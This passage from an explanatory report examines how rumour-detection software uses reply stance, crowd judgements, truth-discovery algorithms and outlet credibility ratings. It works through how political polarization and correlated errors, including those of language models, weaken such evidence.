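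The evidence on dialect is much weaker. According to the abstract, models wrongly associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results show very little difference between dialects, and only one model, FLAN-T5, showed a slight tendency to do this. The average size of the dialect gap was between 0.04 and 0.09 for the five models. That average ignores each gap's sign, so random variation alone would push it above zero, and only 339 posts were in African American English. The models are also old or small, and the best known are GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.

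A similar bias could affect how software classifies replies to rumours, though Dubreuil and colleagues did not test rumours. If a model associates plain writing with one political side, and that side with believing a rumour, it might label plainly written denials as support. A rewriting test like Lai's could check this by using replies instead of news stories.

### Better models and ambiguous replies

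Most of this evidence can reasonably be criticised for using outdated models and often giving them too little context. Li's Irish tests used Llama-3 and older classifiers, and models available in late 2026 are far more capable. Ameen and colleagues' results partly support this criticism. They labelled 750 Truth Social comments as for, against or neutral towards the post that each one answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with examples and step-by-step reasoning, labelled 83.6 per cent correctly, compared with 76.9 per cent for a conventional classifier trained on the same kind of data. The comments were about political arguments in general rather than rumours, but the task is close to rumour stance detection because the target is another user's claim.

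They also show why the intermediate replies matter. In one example, a comment seems to support the original post when read alone, but opposes it when read with the reply in between. They therefore label each comment's stance towards the post directly above it, then multiply the labels along the chain. With +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, somebody who disputes a denial scores (−1) × (−1) = +1, which counts as support for the original claim. If any reply in the chain is neutral, the method gives no answer for the replies below it.

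Errors build up with this method. If each label has an 83.6 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three labels will be entirely right only 58 per cent of the time. Multiplying the labels also means counting anyone who disagrees with a denial as believing the rumour. If one voter says there are stacks of ballots at Maple Street and another answers "you don't even live in this county", the second has challenged the witness without saying whether the ballots ran out. A model that processes the whole conversation at once could avoid both problems.

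Better models can't remove every error, however, because some replies have no single correct label. For SCRum-9, two native speakers labelled each reply, and a third labelled it too if they disagreed. All annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and usually gave a second choice of label if it was 3 or lower. Li reports that annotators agreed on their first choice only 55 per cent of the time on average, from 40 per cent in German to 62 per cent in French. They gave a second choice in 26 per cent of their 18,280 judgements. Their most common doubt was whether a reply took a side or was only a comment.

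Gemma2-9B's macro F1 rose from 0.527 to 0.626 when the annotators' second choice also counted as correct. Li takes improvements like this as a sign that some apparent errors are plausible alternative readings. That is likely, but any system, even one that is guessing, will score higher when some questions have two accepted answers.

The reply "Of course Maple Street ran out. Of course it did." could come from an angry believer or from somebody mocking the story. If two of three annotators choose support and one chooses deny, a majority vote records support and discards the disagreement. Li and colleagues also offer "soft" labels, which would record this reply as 0.67 support and 0.33 deny. In a thread with ten such replies, majority voting gives ten supporters, while soft labels give 6.7 supporters and 3.3 deniers. The soft count better describes what is known, but a system that reports it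 still needs a rule for handling ambiguous threads.

More context would settle some of these cases. The SCRum-9 annotators had to rely on the two posts alone, and the author's other posts might have shown whether a remark was sarcastic. But using the author's politics to interpret an ambiguous reply is risky. If somebody opposes the candidate who posted the Maple Street rumour, a system may classify their reply as a denial for that reason. It would then be most likely to misread the voter who dislikes the candidate but really was sent home, and that voter's reply is especially useful evidence because it goes against their own side.

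## Why do supporting and denying replies stop indicating whether a rumour is true?

Replies indicate whether a rumour is true only if people would have reacted differently had it been false. On a politically divided topic, many would have reacted the same way. If most people support or deny a rumour according to which party it helps, the balance of replies depends mainly on whose supporters saw the post. Software can then reach the wrong verdict even if it reads every reply correctly.

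### Judging rumours by replies alone

Researchers had good reason to use replies, since official confirmation can take hours and the people replying may include eyewitnesses. Zubiaga, Kochkina and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media Using Sequential Classifiers*, describe the combined stance of replies as a form of the wisdom of the crowd that could flag heavily disputed rumours as possibly false.

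*Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails* (Finn, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2014) describes a tool based on a similar idea. It finds doubting tweets by words such as "hoax" and "fake", then compares their spread through retweets with that of the other tweets. In March 2014 a photo seemed to show a plane in the sea off Gran Canaria. The local emergency service confirmed the crash on Twitter, then said less than ten minutes later that the object was a tugboat. The doubting tweets' score for spread was about three-quarters that of the others, and the tool described people as "dubious" about the claim. After examining more than 100 stories, Finn, Metaxas and Mustafaraj conjectured that claims which meet more scepticism and spread less are more likely to be false.

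*Can Rumour Stance Alone Predict Veracity?* (Dungs, Aker and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of replies as evidence. Dungs and colleagues ignored the text of the tweets and used only the stance of each reply, in order. They used hidden Markov models, which treat a series of observations as the output of an unseen process that moves between a few states. They trained one model on true rumours and another on false ones, estimating how likely a thread was to start in each state and to move from one state to another, and how common each stance was in each state. To judge a new rumour, the system calculates how probable its sequence of stances would be under each model and chooses the model that gives the higher probability.

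In an invented example, the model of true rumours has one state, in which 60 per cent of replies support the rumour and 10 per cent deny it. The model of false rumours starts in the same state. Before each later reply, it has a 50 per cent chance of moving permanently to a doubting state, in which 10 per cent of replies support the rumour and 50 per cent deny it. Suppose a thread runs support, deny, deny:

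- **True model**: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006.
- **False model**: the move could come before the second reply (0.075), before the third (0.0075) or not at all (0.0015), which adds up to 0.084.

This thread is 14 times as probable under the false model as under the true model, so the system classifies the rumour as false. If the same three replies arrive in reverse order, the thread's probability under the false model is only 0.00425, and the system classifies the rumour as true.

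A second version also used how long after the start of the rumour each reply came. Dungs and colleagues tested both versions on 173 rumours from the five large PHEME events (Charlie Hebdo, Ferguson, Germanwings, Ottawa and Sydney), again holding out one event at a time. They report F1 for true rumours only. The counts in the table follow from their precision and recall, and the first row is added for comparison.

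| System | F1 | True rumours identified (of 81) | False rumours identified (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 0.638 | 81 | 0 |
| 33 features of tweets and users | 0.553 | 39 | 71 |
| Those features plus the share of each stance | 0.557 | 39 | 72 |
| Stance in order | 0.756 | 62 | 71 |
| Stance in order, with timing | 0.804 | 78 | 57 |

Replies clearly carried some information about these events. The model that used only stance judged 77 per cent of the rumours correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the system that used the 33 features. But all of the improvement came from recognising more true rumours. Adding the timing gave the best F1 but identified the fewest false rumours, which makes it a poor choice for debunking.

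The method also works poorly with only the first ten tweets of each rumour. F1 fell to 0.658 for stance alone and 0.642 with timing, hardly better than always answering "true". Replacing human stance labels with a classifier's lowered the first model's full-thread F1 only slightly, to 0.738, but cut the number of false rumours it identified from 71 to 50.

Ferguson again provides little evidence about political division. Dungs and colleagues counted 32 of its 34 rumours as false, probably because they treated its many unverified rumours as false. With only two true rumours, two extra mistakes were enough to lower F1 from 0.800 for stance alone to 0.400 with timing.

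### What ten replies are worth

The wisdom of the crowd depends on people making separate judgements that are right more often than wrong. Suppose ten people reply to the Maple Street rumour, each judges it independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Seven support it and three deny it. A supporting reply has a probability of 0.7 if the rumour is true and 0.3 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds of truth by 0.7/0.3. A denial multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. Three of the supporting replies cancel out the three denials, which leaves four:

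(0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30

If the odds were even beforehand, the rumour is now about 97 per cent likely to be true.

The figure of 70 per cent is realistic for people who judge alone. In *Social Correction on Social Media* (Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), 150 students at an Australian university each judged 20 claims, wrote a comment on each, and said whether they would really post it. Of the comments they would post, 79 per cent of those disputing a claim and 68 per cent of those endorsing one were right. Among the same comments, 77 per cent of those on true claims endorsed the claim, and 70 per cent of those on false claims disputed it. At these rates, seven endorsements and three disputes multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 26, close to the simple calculation. However, the students could not see one another's comments, and the researchers had chosen claims that people were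 likely to comment on.

Now suppose that only a fifth of the people who might reply judge the rumour this way. The rest follow their political camp, and 70 per cent of them support the rumour whether or not it is true. The chance that a reply supports the rumour is then:

- **If it is true**: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.70
- **If it is false**: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

The chances of a denial are 0.30 and 0.38. The same ten replies now give:

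(0.70 / 0.62)⁷ × (0.30 / 0.38)³ ≈ 1.15

Even odds become a probability of about 53 per cent. Software that still assumes independent judgement would report 97 per cent.

The system rarely has an exact figure for how the camps were divided among the people who saw the post. More replies would solve this problem if it did, but a small error in that figure can reverse the answer. The next table keeps the same seven-to-three split and changes only the share of camp followers who support the rumour.

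| Camp followers who support the rumour | Effect of 10 replies on the odds | Effect of 100 replies on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | × 1.5 | × 51 |
| 70% | × 1.15 | × 4.1 |
| 80% | × 0.84 | × 0.18 |

If 60 per cent of the camp followers support the rumour, a hundred replies are strong evidence that it is true. If 80 per cent do, the same hundred replies suggest that it is false, because a true rumour should have attracted even more support. A system that uses only the replies cannot distinguish these cases. This share could easily vary by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the ballots, such as whether the candidate or a critic shared the post first.

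The order of replies could mislead a hidden Markov model in the same way. The candidate's followers may see a true rumour first and support it, before an opponent shares the post and the opponent's followers deny it. Support followed by denials is also the pattern when people believe a false rumour until somebody corrects it. Dungs and colleagues accept that stance may develop differently at different events, and suggest taking the type of event into account in training.

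### Do people really reply by camp?

The one-fifth share is invented, and no study described here has measured the real one. The evidence that party loyalty affects what people believe is better. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which an AI fact-checker assessed headlines. When its verdict on a true headline was uncertain, participants were less likely to believe the headline if it went against their party. This did not hold for true headlines that it identified correctly. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) collected people's reasons for disbelieving news claims. Some rejected a claim because it seemed to advance an agenda, generally on partisan issues. One participant doubted a claim about gun deaths partly because "the source has a liberal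 bias".

A false rumour may also meet no denials if only one camp is discussing it. Shortly before the 2016 American election, a false story spread that Hillary Clinton and other Democrats were involved in a child-abuse ring at a Washington pizza restaurant. In *Investigating the infamous #Pizzagate conspiracy theory*, Metaxas and Finn used TwitterTrails to examine tweets with the #Pizzagate hashtag. Political stories typically show at least two groups of accounts, but this one had a single dense group, whose profiles often included "trump" and "#maga", and hardly any scepticism. By the tool's rule, the absence of doubt should have counted in the story's favour. The search may have missed denials from people who discussed the story without the hashtag.

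Heavy scepticism can mislead too. In September 2015 people shared a photo that supposedly showed a refugee attacking German police with an Islamic State flag. TwitterTrails reported that people were "extremely doubtful", which was the right conclusion. But 866 of the 1,203 retweets it found were of one newspaper, *The Independent*, which had debunked the photo, so the crowd's apparent doubt mostly reflected that newspaper's judgment.

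Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2017), in *Everything I Disagree With is #FakeNews*, studied the division on a much larger scale. Over 19 days in May 2017, they collected 833,962 tweets from 374,191 users. These were tweets that contained "fake news", "post-truth" or "alternative fact", and other tweets that shared the same links. They could estimate political leaning for only 29 per cent of the users, which they did by starting with the accounts of known politicians and parties and tracing who retweeted whom in a separate set of 246 million tweets about American politics.

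They then averaged the leanings of the people who had shared each link. A link shared equally by both camps would score near 0, and one shared only by committed supporters of one party would score near 1. Links that people tagged as fake news more often had more one-sided audiences, while links with more reactions overall had less one-sided audiences, perhaps because they had reached both camps. Among the outlets shared in these discussions, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* were prominent with Democratic-leaning users, and Breitbart and Fox News with Republican-leaning ones.

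These results are clearer evidence that audiences are divided than that people call something fake because they disagree with it. Ribeiro and colleagues read 75 of the links with the most reactions and found no article that came from an outlet one camp trusted but was shared mainly by the other. People more often tagged a link from their own side. For example, Republican-leaning users shared a *New York Post* story about the FBI clearing Trump's adviser Michael Flynn, and "fake news" referred to other outlets' reporting on Flynn. The closest example of direct disagreement was a tweet, shared mainly by Democratic-leaning users, in which Trump called the Russia story "a total hoax".

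Ribeiro and colleagues did not check whether the tagged stories were true, so a one-sided label could still have been correct. They also say they could not measure how often people used the term merely to disagree. Even so, they seem right to warn that a system that learns from what users call fake may become biased towards one political side.

*Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020), a theoretical paper, models a population that includes partisans who never check anything and always repeat what they already believed. In this model, adding more partisans does not change how common the truth and the rumour are among everybody else, because the others expect to hear more rumours and so check more often. This may protect the beliefs of people who check, but it would do little for a system that counts replies. If the independent fifth in the Maple Street example checked carefully enough to be right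 90 per cent of the time, the ten replies would multiply the odds by only 1.3, up from 1.15.

### Division as an early warning

Division can still help predict where misinformation will appear. *Polarization and Fake News* (Del Vicario, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Italian Facebook posts from the second half of 2016, using about 334,000 from 58 newspaper pages and 52,000 from 17 pages known for hoaxes or unsubstantiated stories. To predict which topics would appear on both kinds of page, the researchers used software to identify the people, places and subjects in each post and score its tone from −1 to 1.

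One of the most useful clues was the gap between the most positive and most negative posts on a topic. If posts about a politician ranged from −0.5 to 0.7, the gap would be 1.2, enough to count as controversial in either sample. Other clues included how far the tone of the comments differed from that of the posts, and whether a topic had a devoted group of commenters. In the sample with all these clues, the best classifier labelled 77 per cent of topics correctly. When it predicted that a topic would attract hoax pages, it was right 87 per cent of the time, but it found only half of the topics that did.

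These predictions may have worked because of how many posts a topic attracted rather than how polarised it was. The gap between the most extreme posts can only grow as pages publish more, so a topic that interests both newspapers and hoax pages will tend to have a wider gap even if it is no more polarised. The number of posts on a topic was also among the most useful clues. It is also unclear how early the warning would come, since hoax pages usually took up a topic within about a day of newspapers first covering it.

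Even a perfect warning of this kind would apply to a whole topic, which can include both true and false claims. Suppose a system flags "polling stations in this county" on the morning of the election. Officials could prepare by having delivery receipts ready and assigning someone to answer questions. But the flag applies equally to the false claim that Maple Street has run out of ballots and the true claim that it received an extra delivery. At most, the system could start with a higher estimated probability that any given claim on the topic is false. It would still need other evidence to tell which claims are true.

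Del Vicario and colleagues also built a classifier for individual posts that was 91 per cent accurate, but this figure does not measure how well it judged claims. The researchers labelled every post from a hoax page as fake, even if the story was accurate, and every post from a newspaper as genuine. Many of the classifier's most useful features were things like length and punctuation, so it may have learned to recognise the writing style of these pages.

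### Replies that go against their own side

It would help most to know which replies go against the writer's political interest. Suppose the Maple Street rumour helps party A, because it suggests that officials are turning A's voters away. As before, a fifth of A's supporters judge independently and are right 70 per cent of the time, and the rest always support the rumour. So the only A supporters who deny it are independent judges who think it is false. The chance that an A supporter denies it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 if the rumour is true, and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if it is false. Such a denial multiplies the odds that the rumour is true by 0.06/0.14, or 0.43, the same as a denial from somebody known to be independent.

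A denial from party B, whose loyal supporters always deny the rumour, multiplies the odds by only 0.91. The same count can therefore lead to opposite conclusions:

| Seven supporting replies | Three denials | Effect on the odds of truth |
|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | × 1.4 |
| From A | From A | × 0.15 |

Supporting replies from B's side would be equally useful as evidence that the rumour is true, because a B supporter who reports being sent home without voting has no obvious party reason to say so.

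Some people will deny a rumour that helps their party for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, such as a grudge against the candidate, and opponents may pose as members of the party. If 5 per cent of A's apparent supporters always denied the rumour, a denial from an apparent supporter of A would multiply the odds that it is true by 0.58 instead of 0.43, which is weaker evidence but still much stronger than a denial from a supporter of B. An organised group of fake accounts could do more damage, especially once people knew that the system gave such replies extra weight.

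In practice, it is hard to tell which camp people belong to. Ribeiro and colleagues had 246 million political tweets and could still identify the camp of fewer than a third of their users. They suggest instead looking for users who are not very partisan and relying more on their judgement of what is false. That seems reasonable, but they did not test whether those users are more accurate, and somebody who rarely posts about politics may also know less about it.

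Photographs and documents would help too, because people can check them without knowing the writer's politics. But simply counting them could favour the rumour, because Zubiaga and colleagues found that supporting tweets were more likely than denials to come with evidence. This makes sense, since a photo of an empty ballot box is easy to take, while someone who voted without trouble has little reason to photograph anything. The system would therefore have to examine what the photos show.

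Ordinary replies don't include a probability, but a platform could also ask people how sure they are. In *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), groups judged true and false news stories and then saw one another's answers. People who exchanged probabilities were more likely to revise their judgements in the right direction than people who exchanged yes-or-no verdicts. Party differences shrank only in the groups that used probabilities. On a platform, however, people who want to help their party could claim to be 100 per cent sure.

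## How can a system judge a source's credibility when sources take sides?

A system can infer which sources are reliable from who agrees with whom, or it can look up existing ratings of outlets. Both work best when the sources or raters make unrelated mistakes. People on the same political side often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Grouping sources by political side before judging their claims may help, although the main test of this idea was small. Outlet ratings can draw on people from both sides, but they are little help in judging any single story.

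### Truth discovery, step by step

Truth discovery estimates which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, without any truth labels. Each estimate depends on the other, because a reliable source is one whose claims are mostly true, and a claim is more likely to be true if reliable sources make it. The usual solution, expectation maximisation, starts with a guess and improves the two estimates in turn:

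1. Guess how reliable each source is, for example by trusting them all equally.
2. Use those guesses to estimate the probability that each claim is true.
3. Use those probabilities to estimate each source's reliability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five accounts each say "true" or "false" about seven claims on election day. Two of the accounts are careful and three are careless. On each of six claims, one careless account disagrees with the other four, and each careless account does so twice. The seventh claim is the Maple Street rumour, which all three careless accounts call true and both careful ones call false.

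With equal trust, the first pass is a simple vote. The rumour gets a probability of 0.60, and the majority answer on each of the other claims gets 0.80. An account's reliability is the average probability of the answers it gave, which is 0.743 for the careful accounts and 0.600 for the careless ones. On the second pass, an account with reliability r multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r) if it supports the rumour, and by the inverse if it denies it. Starting from even odds, the rumour gets:

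(0.600 / 0.400)³ × (0.257 / 0.743)² ≈ 0.40

This gives a probability of 0.29, which falls to 0.04 after a third pass. The software's result goes against the three-to-two majority because the careful accounts agreed with nearly everybody else on the other claims.

Real accounts say nothing about most claims, so practical versions also have to model silence. In 2018 Shao, Yao and colleagues, in *A Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Unguided Social Sensing*, gave each source one rate for posting true claims and another for posting false ones. If qⱼ is the current probability that claim j is true, the first rate is:

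a = (sum of qⱼ over the claims the source posted) / (sum of qⱼ over all claims)

The second rate, b, uses 1 − qⱼ instead. Suppose there are 20 claims whose probabilities add up to 12, and an account posted three of them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Then a is 2.4/12, or 0.2, and b is 0.6/8, or 0.075. A post from this account multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a/b, about 2.7.

All of this assumes that agreement is a sign of truth. Shao and colleagues give the example of witnesses to a robbery in which the getaway car was blue. Witnesses who get the colour wrong could name any of a dozen others, so they are unlikely to agree by accident.

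### When sources share their mistakes

The calculation multiplies the sources' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Once we know whether a claim is true, one source's mistake should not change the probability that another source made it too.

Political camps break this assumption. Suppose ten accounts judge seven claims and split by party every time, six against four. The first vote gives the larger camp's answer a probability of 0.60 on every claim, so its members get a reliability of 0.60 and their opponents 0.40. On the second pass, the software uses these reliabilities to weight the votes, and the odds in favour of the larger camp's answer rise to (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. It therefore assigns that answer a probability of 98 per cent on every claim, whether or not the answer is true.

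A standard formula from statistics shows how much evidence is lost when errors are correlated. If n equally reliable sources have errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 sources and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 100/20.8, or about five independent sources. Twenty such sources count as about four, and a thousand count as slightly less than five, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. Adding more people from the same camp therefore adds very little information. The formula simplifies real camps, where errors correlate more strongly within a camp than between camps, but the same problem applies.

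Copying is the easiest cause to deal with. Wang, Al Amin and colleagues (2014), in *Using Humans as Sensors*, treated people on social media as unreliable sensors. Their algorithm, EM-Social, uses a network of who tends to repeat whom. When an account posts a claim that someone upstream in that network has already posted, the algorithm treats the post as a possible copy and usually gives it less weight.

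Two partisans can also make the same mistake without following each other. Shao and colleagues tried to detect this by comparing accounts' past posts. They use the analogy of a take-home exam with an almost endless list of questions, where two students who choose to answer nearly the same few have probably been copying, whether or not their answers are right. The overlap is the number of claims both accounts have posted, divided by the number that at least one of them has posted. Two accounts with 30 claims each, 24 of them in common, score 24/36, or 0.67. In the simulations, any pair above 0.5 counted as a single source.

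Shao and colleagues' algorithm also sets a minimum probability for any claim that several seemingly independent sources make. With their settings the minimum is 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.75 for three sources and 0.94 for five, so mistaking partisans for independent witnesses can give a false claim a high probability. They tested this on tweets about the 2017 battle for Mosul, altering the data so that several unconnected accounts made some of the false claims. The new algorithm appeared to do worse than EM-Social when it didn't compare sources' past posts, but adding that comparison made it better than both EM-Social and the version without it.

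Past posts are only a rough guide to whether sources are independent. If two voters from the same party share the same stories every day, the algorithm would count them as one witness, even if they were turned away from Maple Street separately.

### Separate networks for each side

*Crowd-Sensing with Polarized Sources* (Al Amin, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2014) adapted truth discovery to a divided public. Al Amin's doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Exploitation of Information Propagation Patterns in Social Sensing* (2017), gives the fullest account of the work.

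The data came from Egypt in 2013, after the army removed President Mohamed Morsi. Over four months the researchers collected 4.3 million tweets that mentioned Egypt, Morsi or Cairo, or came from within 100 miles of Cairo. They grouped tweets with nearly the same wording into cascades and treated each cascade as one claim. They labelled the 1,000 largest cascades by hand. These contained about 95,000 tweets from 44,000 accounts, and 199 of the claims were pro-Morsi, 109 were anti-Morsi and 692 were neutral. About half of the accounts posted almost entirely pro-Morsi claims, and more than a fifth posted almost entirely anti-Morsi ones. The rest posted both kinds.

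EM-Social would use all these claims to build one network of who repeats whom. Al Amin instead built three, one each for pro, anti and neutral claims. An account can appear in all three, because each network describes how one kind of claim spreads rather than who belongs to which camp. If one account keeps posting the same claims soon after another, the method links them and infers that the earlier poster is influencing the later one.

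This matters for neutral accounts, as an invented case shows. Nadia takes no side, but she often repeats traffic news from Omar, who supports Morsi. Omar posts that soldiers have fired on a march, and Nadia, who was there, posts the same thing. Because she has repeated his traffic news, the pooled network contains a link from Omar to Nadia, and the algorithm treats her report as a probable copy. The pro network has no such link, because she has never repeated Omar's political claims, so her report counts as independent.

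This happened widely in the Egyptian data. More than 98 per cent of neutral accounts had different neighbours in the pooled network than in the pro and anti networks. For strongly partisan accounts, the pooled network was right about 80 per cent of the time, because they mostly posted one kind of claim. Al Amin's further checks suggested that pooling exaggerated how much neutral accounts depended on others, so the algorithm was discounting the people whose errors were least likely to match those of either camp.

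The new method also gives each account separate reliability scores for pro, anti and neutral claims, because somebody may pass on anything that helps their own side while checking other claims carefully. The algorithm then solves a separate problem for each kind of claim.

On the 1,000 claims, the new method accepted 700 as true and the pooled method accepted 778. They agreed on 662. One person, who did not know which method had accepted which claim, researched the rest.

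| Result of the check | Only the separate method accepted | Only the pooled method accepted |
|---|---|---|
| True | 25 | 72 |
| False | 1 | 10 |
| Not factual (slogans, opinions) | 12 | 34 |
| Total | 38 | 116 |

The share of factual claims that were false fell from 12 per cent (10 of 82) in one column to 4 per cent (1 of 26) in the other. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the 11 false claims had been spread at random among all 108 factual claims, the smaller group would have contained at most one of them about 20 per cent of the time.

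The separate method also accepted fewer claims than the pooled method: nine fewer false ones and 47 fewer true ones. That trade-off may suit a service that repeats claims as news, but raising the pooled method's threshold for acceptance might have produced a similar result. The error rates cover only the claims on which the methods disagreed, so they do not show how often either method was wrong overall. Since Al Amin changed the networks and the reliability scores together, it is also unclear which change helped.

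The method also requires a label for which side each claim favours. Hand labelling was enough for 1,000 claims. For larger sets, Al Amin passed the labels from claims to the accounts that posted them, and then to those accounts' other claims, a step described in the thesis as an approximation. The benefit may also be smaller for less popular claims. Of the 400 largest cascades, 39 per cent took a side, compared with 15 per cent of the 5,000 largest, and the two methods agreed more often as the set grew.

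### Finding the camps automatically

A claim's text does not reliably show which side it favours. In 2016 the Ukrainian singer Jamala won the Eurovision Song Contest, and one tweet said she had performed the same song at a concert in Kiev a year earlier. The tweet was an argument for disqualifying her, because the contest required an original song, even though it sounds like praise. The people who shared it generally understood this. Al Amin, Aggarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Unveiling Polarization in Social Networks*, therefore ignored the text and used only who had shared what.

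They began with a large table that has a row for each account and a column for each claim, with a 1 wherever an account posted a claim. Matrix factorisation approximates this table using a few numbers for each row and column. (Community Notes uses a related method to score corrections.) With two camps, each account gets two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each claim gets v₁ and v₂. The estimate for a cell is:

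u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

An account's numbers combine how active it is with how strongly it belongs to each camp, and a claim's numbers combine how widely it spread with which camp it suits. An account with (0.9, 0.0) will probably share a claim with (0.8, 0.1), since the estimate is 0.72. For a claim with (0.1, 0.8), the estimate is only 0.09.

The software starts with random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the table. It adds a penalty when accounts that often repeat each other get different numbers. Neutral claims make the camps harder to separate, and different starting numbers can produce different camps, so the researchers ran the process 20 times and combined the runs that agreed.

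The score is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random pro claim ranks nearer the pro end than a random anti claim does. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table compares factorisation with software that divides the network into two tightly linked groups, with the better of two sentiment tools, and with EM-Social's credibility scores.

| Topic | Factorisation | Network division | Sentiment | EM-Social |
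|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morsi, Egypt | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Jamala, Eurovision | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Donald Trump, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Factorisation helped most in the Egyptian data, where 69 per cent of the claims were neutral and accounts from both camps shared them. In the Trump data, only about a tenth of the claims were neutral, and simply dividing the network worked nearly as well.

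EM-Social was built to find true claims, not political sides, but the last column shows that its credibility scores still separated pro from anti claims fairly well in the Trump data. One side's claims may have been more accurate, or the algorithm may have learned to trust one camp, as it did in the ten-account example.

These scores count only pro and anti claims, so they don't show how well the method recognises neutral ones, which Al Amin's truth-finding method also needs. The researchers also set the software to look for two camps, so it would find two even in a dispute with three sides or none. Camps can change quickly. Al Amin's thesis reports that after one divisive election the clusters blended back together as people moved on to other subjects. A system would therefore have to keep re-identifying the camps, and even perfect separation would not show whether the claims each camp shares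 are true.

### Rating whole outlets

Truth discovery needs many claims from the same accounts, which a new rumour may not provide. A simpler option is to use experts' existing ratings of news outlets. NewsGuard, a company, scores outlets from 0 to 100 on criteria such as factual accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website, rates their factual reporting and political leaning.

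A rating describes an outlet's general habits, but a debunking system has to judge individual stories. If 30 per cent of a low-rated outlet's stories are false, software that labels all its stories false will be wrong 70 per cent of the time. The Italian hoax study discussed earlier had this weakness because it counted every story from a hoax page as fake.

Outlets with high credibility scores also publish false stories. NewsGuard describes a false claim from June 2025 that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. *The Telegraph* in Britain and News.com.au in Australia both spread it, although NewsGuard had scored them 75 and 100. One example can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a high score can mislead on the kind of fast-moving story that needs checking.

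A rating makes more sense as a starting point that other evidence can change. If nine in ten of an outlet's stories are true, its report about Maple Street starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour. A delivery receipt for the extra ballots might be 20 times as likely to exist if the report is false. Finding one would lower the odds to 9 to 20, a probability of 31 per cent. This only works when there is an outlet to rate, and the original Maple Street post came from an ordinary user.

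Organisations that rate news sources largely agree with one another. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes how Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's and Media Bias/Fact Check's, found them highly consistent, and merged them into one list of 11,520 websites. Such agreement makes it less likely that a rating depends on one reviewer's whim. But reviewers with similar training may share blind spots, and if the errors of six organisations had a correlation of 0.5, the six would count as fewer than two independent ones.

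### Ratings by the public

A politically mixed public might avoid some of those blind spots. According to Yang and Menczer, an experiment by Pennycook and Rand found that people's ratings of news sources varied with their politics, but both sides' combined ratings correlated strongly with experts' ratings. Averaging works because opposite biases cancel out. If a left-leaning outlet deserves 0.6, Democrats might give it 0.8 and Republicans 0.4, which average to 0.6. Averaging would not correct a mistake that both groups make.

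*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) gives more recent figures on how far apart the groups can be. It compares surveys of the public with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for 27 American and 20 German outlets. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two groups put the outlets in the same order and −1 if one order reverses the other.

| Group | Correlation with experts |
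|---|---|
| US Democrats | 0.72 |
| US Independents | 0.77 |
| US Republicans | −0.47 |
| US public overall | 0.70 |
| Germans who agree with mainstream media | 0.86 |
| Germans on the conservative right | 0.40 |
| Germans who reject mainstream media | −0.08 |
| German public overall | 0.77 |

Republicans tended to trust the outlets that experts rated lower, but with so few outlets, this result did not pass the study's strict test of statistical significance. Americans' overall ratings still followed the experts' ratings fairly closely, which supports Pennycook and Rand's finding. A system that surveyed only one party could get a very different ranking.

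Not every study finds that laypeople do well. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), non-experts chose criteria, looked at an outlet's pages and then justified a verdict. Their verdicts had little or no relation to NewsGuard's. The findings may conflict because people answering a survey can rely on an outlet's reputation, while those in the experiment had to judge what was in front of them. If so, mixed panels may be useful for well-known outlets but of little help with an unfamiliar site that appears during an election.

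### Ratings by language models

Language models can rate thousands of outlets cheaply. In the 2025 revision of their study, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar address.

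On sites that every model rated, the average correlation between two models was 0.79, but between a model and the experts it was only 0.50. The models must therefore share many errors. If the expert ratings are correct, the correlation between two models' errors is roughly:

(0.79 − 0.50²) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.72

By the earlier formula, nine such models count as about 1.3 independent raters. Averaging several models' ratings would therefore add little. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text.

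Most of the models also favoured the left. Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' score from each model's score, then compared the differences for outlets shared mostly by Democrats with those for outlets shared mostly by Republicans. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models overrated the Democratic group more than the Republican one. Loru and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave six models the text of outlets' home pages. The models recognised 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but the worst model also classed 35 per cent of the reliable ones as unreliable. This error was most common for right-leaning outlets, so software that relied on these verdicts would wrongly flag them more often.

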